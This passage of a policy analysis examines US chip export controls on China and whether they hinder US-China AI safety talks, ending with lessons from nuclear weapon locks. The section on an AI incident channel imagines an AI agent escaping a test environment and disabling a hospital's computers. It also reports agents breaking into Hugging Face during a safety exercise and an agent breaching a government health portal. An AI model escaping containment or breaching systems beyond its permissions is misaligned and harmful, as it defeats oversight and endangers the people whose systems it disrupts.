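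Some market analysts are much more optimistic. The broker Bernstein projects that China's capacity to make AI chips will exceed its demand by 2028, according to Forkast. This projection is hard to reconcile with the memory shortage unless demand grows far more slowly than AI developers expect.

China has few chips to export in the meantime. In December 2025 the Council on Foreign Relations found no evidence of a large AI cluster outside China that a Chinese company owned and ran. The 35,000 Nvidia chips that Washington planned to sell the United Arab Emirates that year had half the processing power of all the AI chips Huawei made in China.

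### What China was doing before 2022

China's drive for self-sufficiency is older than the chip controls. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* notes that Beijing named lithography as a strategic technology in its 2006 medium- and long-term science plan. The state set up its first national chip fund, of 139 billion yuan, in 2014, and in 2015 it published Made in China 2025, an industrial plan for replacing imported technology. It added a second fund of 204 billion yuan in 2019 and a third of 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) in 2024.

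The third fund was 69 per cent larger than the second, which was 47 per cent larger than the first. That looks like some acceleration after 2022, but three funds are too few to establish a trend, and provinces and cities also spend heavily on chips. The second fund is also an imperfect example of policy before American pressure, because the United States had put Huawei on its trade blacklist a few months earlier.

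Older kinds of chips, which the controls mostly left alone, offer a better comparison. China could buy the machines for making these fairly freely and still built a huge industry, so Beijing evidently wanted its own chips even without an embargo. China now makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which are widely used in cars and consumer electronics, according to *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, an Economist article reprinted in Hindustan Times.

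The controls did change what the money went to and who bought the chips. CSIS says the third fund has given priority to chipmaking equipment since the controls escalated. Huawei had TSMC make its AI chips in 2019, but moved production to mainland China after American restrictions cut it off from TSMC. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which had little reason to buy Huawei's chips while they could get better ones from Nvidia, have now placed large orders. The controls thus gave Huawei several demanding customers, which subsidies for factories don't provide.

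The controls therefore probably sped up China's AI chip industry without starting the wider drive for self-sufficiency. Nobody can say by how many years, because that would require knowing how the industry would have developed if China had kept its access to Nvidia chips.

### Beijing's answer to the H200

The H200 decision is the closest thing to a test of whether lifting chip controls would reverse China's drive for self-sufficiency. In December 2025 Washington offered China the H200, a chip that Huawei didn't expect to surpass until the end of 2027. If Beijing wanted its own chips only because it couldn't buy American ones, it should have accepted the offer readily.

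Beijing resisted imports, and Bresnick wrote in June 2026 that it had still not approved them. The Korea Times reports that by September Beijing had let a small number of companies buy capped quantities of H200s, and that Nvidia had taken a $400 million charge for excess stock.

Chinese companies were much keener than Beijing to buy American chips. House of Representatives committee documents cited in Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments* indicate that Chinese companies sought 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips in the six months to May 2026. The Commerce Department licensed 879,000. If each counts as one H100-equivalent, the licensed chips alone would have matched Huawei's entire output for the year. It's unclear how many arrived, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. However many arrived, Beijing passed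 up much computing power that Chinese companies wanted.

When China earlier blocked imports of the weaker H20, McGuire called it almost certainly a negotiating tactic to obtain better chips. Beijing still hesitated when offered the far better H200, which counts against his reading, although Beijing may have been holding out for Blackwell chips. A simpler explanation is that Beijing wanted to protect its chipmakers without crippling its AI companies, and settled on capped purchases as a compromise.

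This is good evidence that selling chips won't make Beijing give up on self-sufficiency now, but weak evidence about what caused the drive. By December 2025, China had faced three years of controls and had seen Washington block and unblock the H20 within a few months. That could have created distrust that persists even after the controls are lifted. A government that had never lost access might have been content to keep buying.

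Bresnick concludes that selling chips gives China capability without making it dependent. He describes a strategy in which Chinese companies use American chips for as long as they can get them, while the state builds a replacement. Beijing has told data centres to buy more than half their chips from Chinese producers, and chip factories to buy half their tools at home. He thinks strict controls would now add little to China's push for self-sufficiency, which is going ahead anyway, and would hold back its AI in the meantime. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that three million H200s would have given China more computing power in 2026 than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029.

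Supporters of sales can reply that every order for Nvidia is one that Huawei loses. This doesn't matter much while a memory shortage limits Huawei's production, because Huawei can probably sell every chip it makes. The argument is stronger for software. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips and, according to Epoch AI, went back to Nvidia after Huawei's own engineers couldn't complete a training run. Problems like that get fixed when many skilled developers run into them. The controls push those developers towards Huawei, and H200 sales would let some of them avoid it. But even on this argument, sales would only slow Huawei somewhat, and they would give Chinese AI a large and immediate gain.

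### Controls on machines

ITIF criticizes chip controls but supports controls on the machines that make chips: "It's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish." Chip controls increase demand for Chinese chips, while equipment controls limit how many of those chips Chinese factories can make. With both in place, Huawei can't meet the demand for its chips.

Controls on chips also take effect sooner than controls on chipmaking machines. Refusing to sell China a chip reduces its computing power immediately, though the chip would have been out of date within a few years. If China is refused a machine, it loses nothing at first, but it eventually goes without all the chips the machine would have made over its working life.

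Lithography machines are the hardest chipmaking tools for China to replace. The most advanced kind prints with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and the Dutch government has kept these machines out of China since 2019. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, instead uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light at 193 nanometres. Its best DUV machines are "immersion" models, which sharpen the image with a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. To print finer features than a single exposure allows, SMIC exposes the most critical layers two, three or four times.

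This is slow and wasteful. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) estimate in *The Lithography Loophole* that Chinese factories need one and a half to two times as much machine time per wafer as TSMC. Industry insiders told The Economist that only about 40 per cent of the resulting chips work, compared with the usual 80 per cent. On those figures, each working chip takes three to four times as much machine time.

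China has responded by buying a lot of machines. Nick Brown, a co-founder of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a new American think tank, told ChinaTalk that China imported about 90 immersion machines a year in 2024 and 2025, nearly two-thirds of those ASML exported. Most of these purchases were legal, because the rules bar only particular companies in China from buying many of these machines. Huawei has also used networks of affiliated companies to get around the restrictions, according to IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*.

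Brown estimated what these machines could produce if China learned to make all the other equipment it needs. Even if every immersion machine now in China made only AI chips, output would be about a tenth of American production through 2035. If imports continue at the recent rate, he thinks China could nearly match American production in ten years, but only if American growth tapers off and China gives priority to AI chips. Brown wants to stop the imports, but his estimate for the existing machines is generous to China.

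### What the MATCH Act would change

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would close this route. According to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026), the Senate bill would give Washington 150 days, with a possible 90-day extension, to persuade allies to adopt matching restrictions. If they refused, the Commerce Department would have to impose American controls on certain foreign-made machines, including immersion DUV tools.

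The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the act was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, and that the Trump administration had given technical advice on it without endorsing it. In early December, Eastland reports, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed to put it in the final version, but Congress still had to pass the bill. Negotiators had softened an important provision that would have barred ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China. ASML would instead need American permission to service them.

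That change could prove useful to Washington. Fedasiuk and Torres say the machines need specialist maintenance about every six months, so Washington could keep granting permission to service them or withhold it.

The Dutch government is lobbying against the act, and ASML's finance chief says it would speed up China's development of competing chipmaking machines. There is some evidence for this. Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. The Economist adds that sales to China help pay for the research that keeps Western toolmakers ahead.

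But China is already trying to replace ASML, even without the act. Tom's Hardware reported in August 2026 that Chinese manufacturers planned to make about five immersion DUV machines that year and roughly 20 in 2027. Twenty is less than a quarter of what China has been importing each year, and it's uncertain how well the Chinese machines will work. Brown doesn't expect China to make enough good machines to expand its AI chip production much until some time in the 2030s. If he's right, the act would deprive China of many more machines than it would prompt China to build.

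The act's grace period is a weakness. Chinese chipmakers stockpiled equipment while the Dutch were still extending their controls, and they could do so again. At 90 machines a year, they could import 60 more in eight months, on top of the 340 or more that The Economist says China already has. The act would also do little in the next year or two, because Huawei's shortage of memory is worse than its shortage of lithography equipment.

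### How long the chokepoint lasts

The H200 episode makes it unlikely that Washington could prolong the chokepoint by selling China chips to keep it dependent. If the controls drove China towards self-sufficiency and can't now undo it, the chokepoint will shrink whatever Washington does about chips, and a regime that relies on it should start soon. If China was going to become self-sufficient anyway, the controls haven't shortened the chokepoint by much. In both of these cases, the number of chipmaking machines China can import or build matters most from here.

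The chokepoint can do much less to keep China itself below a fixed threshold. A twentieth of Huawei's 2026 output is 44,000 H100-equivalents, close to the AI Diffusion Framework's cap of 50,000 for most countries. On paper, a country at that cap could train a frontier model of early 2025 in about two months. Training on Huawei's chips would be harder in practice, because many of them were designed for running models and Huawei's software is still immature. But according to Bresnick, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI has already released a model trained on Chinese chips.

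American control over supplies to other countries will probably last longer. If Huawei exported that same twentieth, it wouldn't fill even one country's cap. Epoch AI's optimistic case has Huawei making 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, and a twentieth of the lower figure would fill the caps of 12 countries. To reach that output, China would have to expand its memory production enormously. Memory factories need DUV machines too, so the MATCH Act could delay China's emergence as a serious second supplier.

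## Have chip controls blocked talks on AI safety?

American and Chinese officials have to discuss the dangers of AI before they can bargain over an agreement, and critics say the chip controls have spoiled that discussion. American officials have openly described the controls as a way to keep the largest possible lead, so when they propose limits on dangerous AI, Chinese officials suspect another attempt to hold China back.

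The suspicion is understandable, because an American official who fears AI and one who only wants to slow China down might make the same request, that Chinese companies stop training models above a certain size. Beijing has to guess the motive from what else Washington does. To take invented numbers, if Beijing initially thinks a safety proposal has a 50 per cent chance of being sincere, and expects an insincere government always to tighten chip controls and a sincere one to do so half the time, then tightening lowers its estimate to 33 per cent. If it expects a sincere government to tighten nine times out of ten, the estimate falls only to 47 per cent. The damage therefore depends on whether Chinese officials can imagine an American who honestly fears AI and also wants to keep chips from China, as Amodei does.

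Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a May 2026 essay by a participant in unofficial meetings between American and Chinese experts, describes this mistrust from the Chinese side. Some Chinese observers think the United States asks for guardrails when its lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large. Chinese experts also worry that joint tests of AI models would let American intelligence collect data on Chinese companies, and that Congress or a later president would undo any deal. A two-country arrangement would also be hard to reconcile with China's support for the United Nations and its claim to speak for developing countries. Lifting the chip controls would not resolve most of these worries.

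If the controls block talks, we would expect China to refuse to meet, spend the meetings complaining about chips, or walk out when Washington adds new restrictions. China has walked out of security talks over other disputes, as in July 2024, when it suspended nuclear arms-control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

### Geneva, May 2024

The first official US-China talks on AI best support the claim that chip controls have blocked talks on AI safety. They took place seven months after Washington widened the controls. According to The Korea Times, former Biden officials say the Chinese delegation tied progress on AI safety to the removal of those controls. Some of the Americans complained privately that the Chinese diplomats didn't seriously engage with the extreme risks they had come to discuss.

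China's foreign ministry said afterwards that its delegation had taken a stern position against American restrictions on Chinese AI, but it also called the exchange professional and constructive. Both governments agree that China raised the controls, but the claim that it made safety conditional on them comes from the American side. The American delegation also raised complaints, including about China's possible misuse of AI. A few months later, the United States organised a meeting of government AI safety institutes in San Francisco and didn't invite China.

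The Biden administration never held a second round of AI talks with China. But in November 2024, two weeks before Washington tightened the chip controls again, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima to leave nuclear decisions to humans. Beijing accepted this narrow commitment on AI even while it was complaining loudly about the controls.

### Beijing, May 2026

AI returned to the agenda after Anthropic developed Mythos. By some accounts, the model could find software flaws and quickly write working attacks that exploited them. Anthropic gave access only to its own researchers, a few partners and vetted security experts. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent urged American banks to prepare for AI-driven attacks, and Singapore's cybersecurity agency asked the operators of critical infrastructure to reassess their defences. On 24 April a Treasury official said AI would be on the agenda when Trump and Xi met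 in Beijing.

Geopolitechs infers from this timing that Mythos probably restarted the talks. That seems likely for Washington, but there is less evidence of how alarmed Beijing was. Chinese officials were slower to commit. On 7 May a foreign ministry spokesman had no information to give about any talks, and the ministry confirmed the dialogue only after the summit, without explaining how it would work. Bessent had already said the two governments would set up a protocol on "best practices" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

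Bessent partly credited the American lead in AI for the talks. The news site Domino Theory quotes him as saying that he didn't think the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were "this far ahead of us". This implies that holding China back makes talks more likely, which is the opposite of the charge that chip controls block them. But the United States was also ahead in 2024, when the Geneva talks made no progress, so its lead can't be the whole explanation.

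Triolo made the opposite prediction that month. Anthropic had called for tighter controls and described Chinese AI as dependent on loopholes and illicit copying. Triolo thought this kind of strategy would make technical talks on safety "harder, not easier". The Beijing summit wasn't a test of his prediction, because Washington had loosened the controls in January by allowing H200 sales.

### Washington, September 2026

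On 20 September Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) says they discussed AI as part of wider trade consultations, where China could have complained about chips. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, who attended, said that nobody brought up export controls in the AI talks. China's foreign ministry also left the controls out of its list of eight results from the summit. Kyle Chan of Brookings found it strange that the controls weren't mentioned, because Xi had regularly raised them with Biden.

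Greer's statement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he also said that the American side had taken national security export controls "off the table" in that week's trade talks. Chinese negotiators may have kept quiet because they already knew the Americans would refuse. Triolo suggested another reason, that neither government wanted to be seen making concessions on chips when feelings at home were so strong. Foreign Minister Wang Yi did say after the summit that the two countries should not "adopt a defensive posture towards each other" in AI, which sounds like a polite reference to the controls.

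At this summit, the resistance to AI limits came from President Trump. He said beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same way, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But Xi called for safeguards at the meeting, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

According to a White House fact sheet reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Two days later, a Chinese spokesman said that Beijing was willing to keep talking but that the UN should remain the main channel for global rules (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with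 U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

### How an incident channel might work

If an AI agent escaped from an American company's test environment and shut down a hospital's computers in Shanghai, Chinese officials might take it for an American cyberattack and retaliate. If the two governments had a working channel, American officials could tell the Chinese within hours that it was an accident and explain how to stop the agent.

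Something close to this has already happened. Reuters reported that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal.

The fact sheet didn't say which incidents would count or what each government would have to disclose. Triolo told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that each country would first have to make its own AI companies tell the government when something goes badly wrong. The two governments would then have to settle how bad an incident must be before one warns the other, and they would probably need technical staff to run the channel. Chan expects the threshold to be serious physical or economic harm.

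Deliberate attacks would be harder to handle than accidents, because a government that had launched an attack would be unlikely to report it, and the victim might not want to reveal how much it knew. Either side could also refuse to talk. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

An incident channel requires very little trust, because each government decides what to send and can ignore what it receives. Neither has to stop training AI models or let in inspectors. McGuire said after the summit that results like these might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, but he still saw some value in the dialogue as a way to build confidence.

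### Shenzhen, November 2026

The next meeting was a much better test of whether chip controls block talks, because Washington tightened the controls just before it. On 10 November Bessent said the two governments expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Within a week the Commerce Department released its rule on renting chips abroad.

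The day before Xi greeted Trump at his plane, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to CNN's *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示 それでも突きつけられる厳しい現実*. The presidents still met on 19 November and discussed AI. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI "under human control", according to Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

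Trump came home with a different position from the one he took in September. He announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails, the two of us", because "there really is no third place" (Ordoñez and Myre, 2026, *The latest from Trump's press conference*). He told NBC that they had agreed guardrails were a good thing, at least on a minimal basis. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they hadn't got into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*.

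The other result was an understanding about military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two descriptions of it that Bessent gave on CNBC. In one, humans would be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, nobody would launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. The second promise is much weaker, because a commander could approve an offensive in the morning and let AI choose every target that day. China's army would find it much easier to accept, since it wants AI partly to make decisions faster than its enemies can.

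The promise may not be binding in either form. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appeared in no written statement after the meeting. Neither government has said how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The public description of the agreement comes from Bessent. Xi's remark about human control is compatible with his account but doesn't mention weapons.

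### Did the controls make a difference?

| Meeting | State of the chip controls | What the two governments agreed on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Tightened seven months earlier | Nothing of substance |
| Lima, November 2024 | Tightened again two weeks later | Humans decide on the use of nuclear weapons |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Loosened four months earlier | To hold a dialogue |
| Washington, September 2026 | H200 sales still allowed | A dialogue and an incident channel |
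| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Tightened days earlier | Unspecified guardrails, and human involvement in military decisions |

The controls don't prevent the two governments from talking. Most of the restrictions stayed in force throughout, and Beijing didn't cancel the Shenzhen meeting because of the new ones, although it had suspended other talks because of Taiwan. Five meetings under two American presidents are too few to say much more about cause and effect.

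A weaker version of the charge is that the controls reduce what China will agree to. These meetings didn't test that, because no proposal would have limited how capable a model either country could build. Washington neither asked China for such a limit nor offered to accept one, and in September Trump didn't want one, so the lack of a limit can't be blamed on the controls. China's willingness to discuss an incident channel also doesn't show that it would accept a limit on its AI while the controls stayed in place. The United States could test this by offering to stop at the same capability as China while keeping the controls.

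Other changes between 2024 and 2026 might explain why the talks went better, most obviously fear of new models. That fear fits the timing in May, and it may also explain Trump's change of position in the autumn. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he announced the guardrails while facing growing technology outages at home, which had led him to replace the White House cyber director. But fear doesn't explain why China stopped bringing up the controls, since a frightened government could still ask for chips.

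Chan's explanation is that Beijing has grown comfortable with the existing controls as its own chip industry has advanced. This explains the silence in September, but if China no longer cared about American chips, it had little reason to threaten countermeasures in November when Washington restricted renting them.

The leaders' wish for a truce explains both reactions better. If Beijing saw the Busan truce as a freeze on new controls, it could tolerate the old ones in September and still object in November. It also had good reasons to keep the summits going, including lower tariffs. Fear could still be why AI was on the agenda, with the truce keeping the dispute over chips out of the talks.

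If the talks depend on the truce, they may end when it does, and the two governments have extended it only until January 2027. On 30 November Washington warned American companies that doing business in China had become riskier, and Beijing accused Washington of "smearing" China, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. Trump and Xi were still due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

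### Locks for nuclear weapons

McGuire's example of cooperation between rivals, the locks on nuclear weapons, comes from a period when the CoCom embargo was in full force. These locks, called permissive action links, prevent a weapon from detonating unless someone enters the right code. President Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962. His officials wanted the Soviet Union to have something similar, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities.

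American officials told Moscow the basic idea behind the locks, partly through a public speech by the Pentagon lawyer John McNaughton in December 1962. The two countries didn't build locks together, and it's unclear how much Soviet engineers used what they heard, so "cooperation" may be too strong a word. Still, the United States shared a safety measure with a rival while refusing to sell it computers. In 1963 the two governments also set up a hotline, and in 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately of nuclear accidents that might lead to war. The AI incident channel closely resembles the 1971 promise.

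Later attempts to share nuclear safety technology went less smoothly. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared several of them, using declassified documents and interviews with participants. In the 1990s the United States withheld more advanced safety technology from China. Ding's explanation is that the early locks were simple enough to describe in a conversation, while later systems were so closely tied to a weapon's design that sharing them required long contact between scientists and risked revealing secrets. The United States did share complex systems with Russia from 1994, the year CoCom closed. The Cold War had ended by then, so the end of the embargo may have mattered less than the better relations that caused it.

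If AI follows the same pattern, the controls should hinder cooperation more as it becomes more technical. Testing a model together can reveal how it works and how to misuse it, whereas telling Beijing that an agent has escaped reveals little. Geopolitechs reports that any inspection of a Chinese model's inner workings would probably cross a red line for Beijing. Chinese officials would have to believe that American inspectors were looking for dangers while another part of the US government was trying to keep Chinese companies behind.
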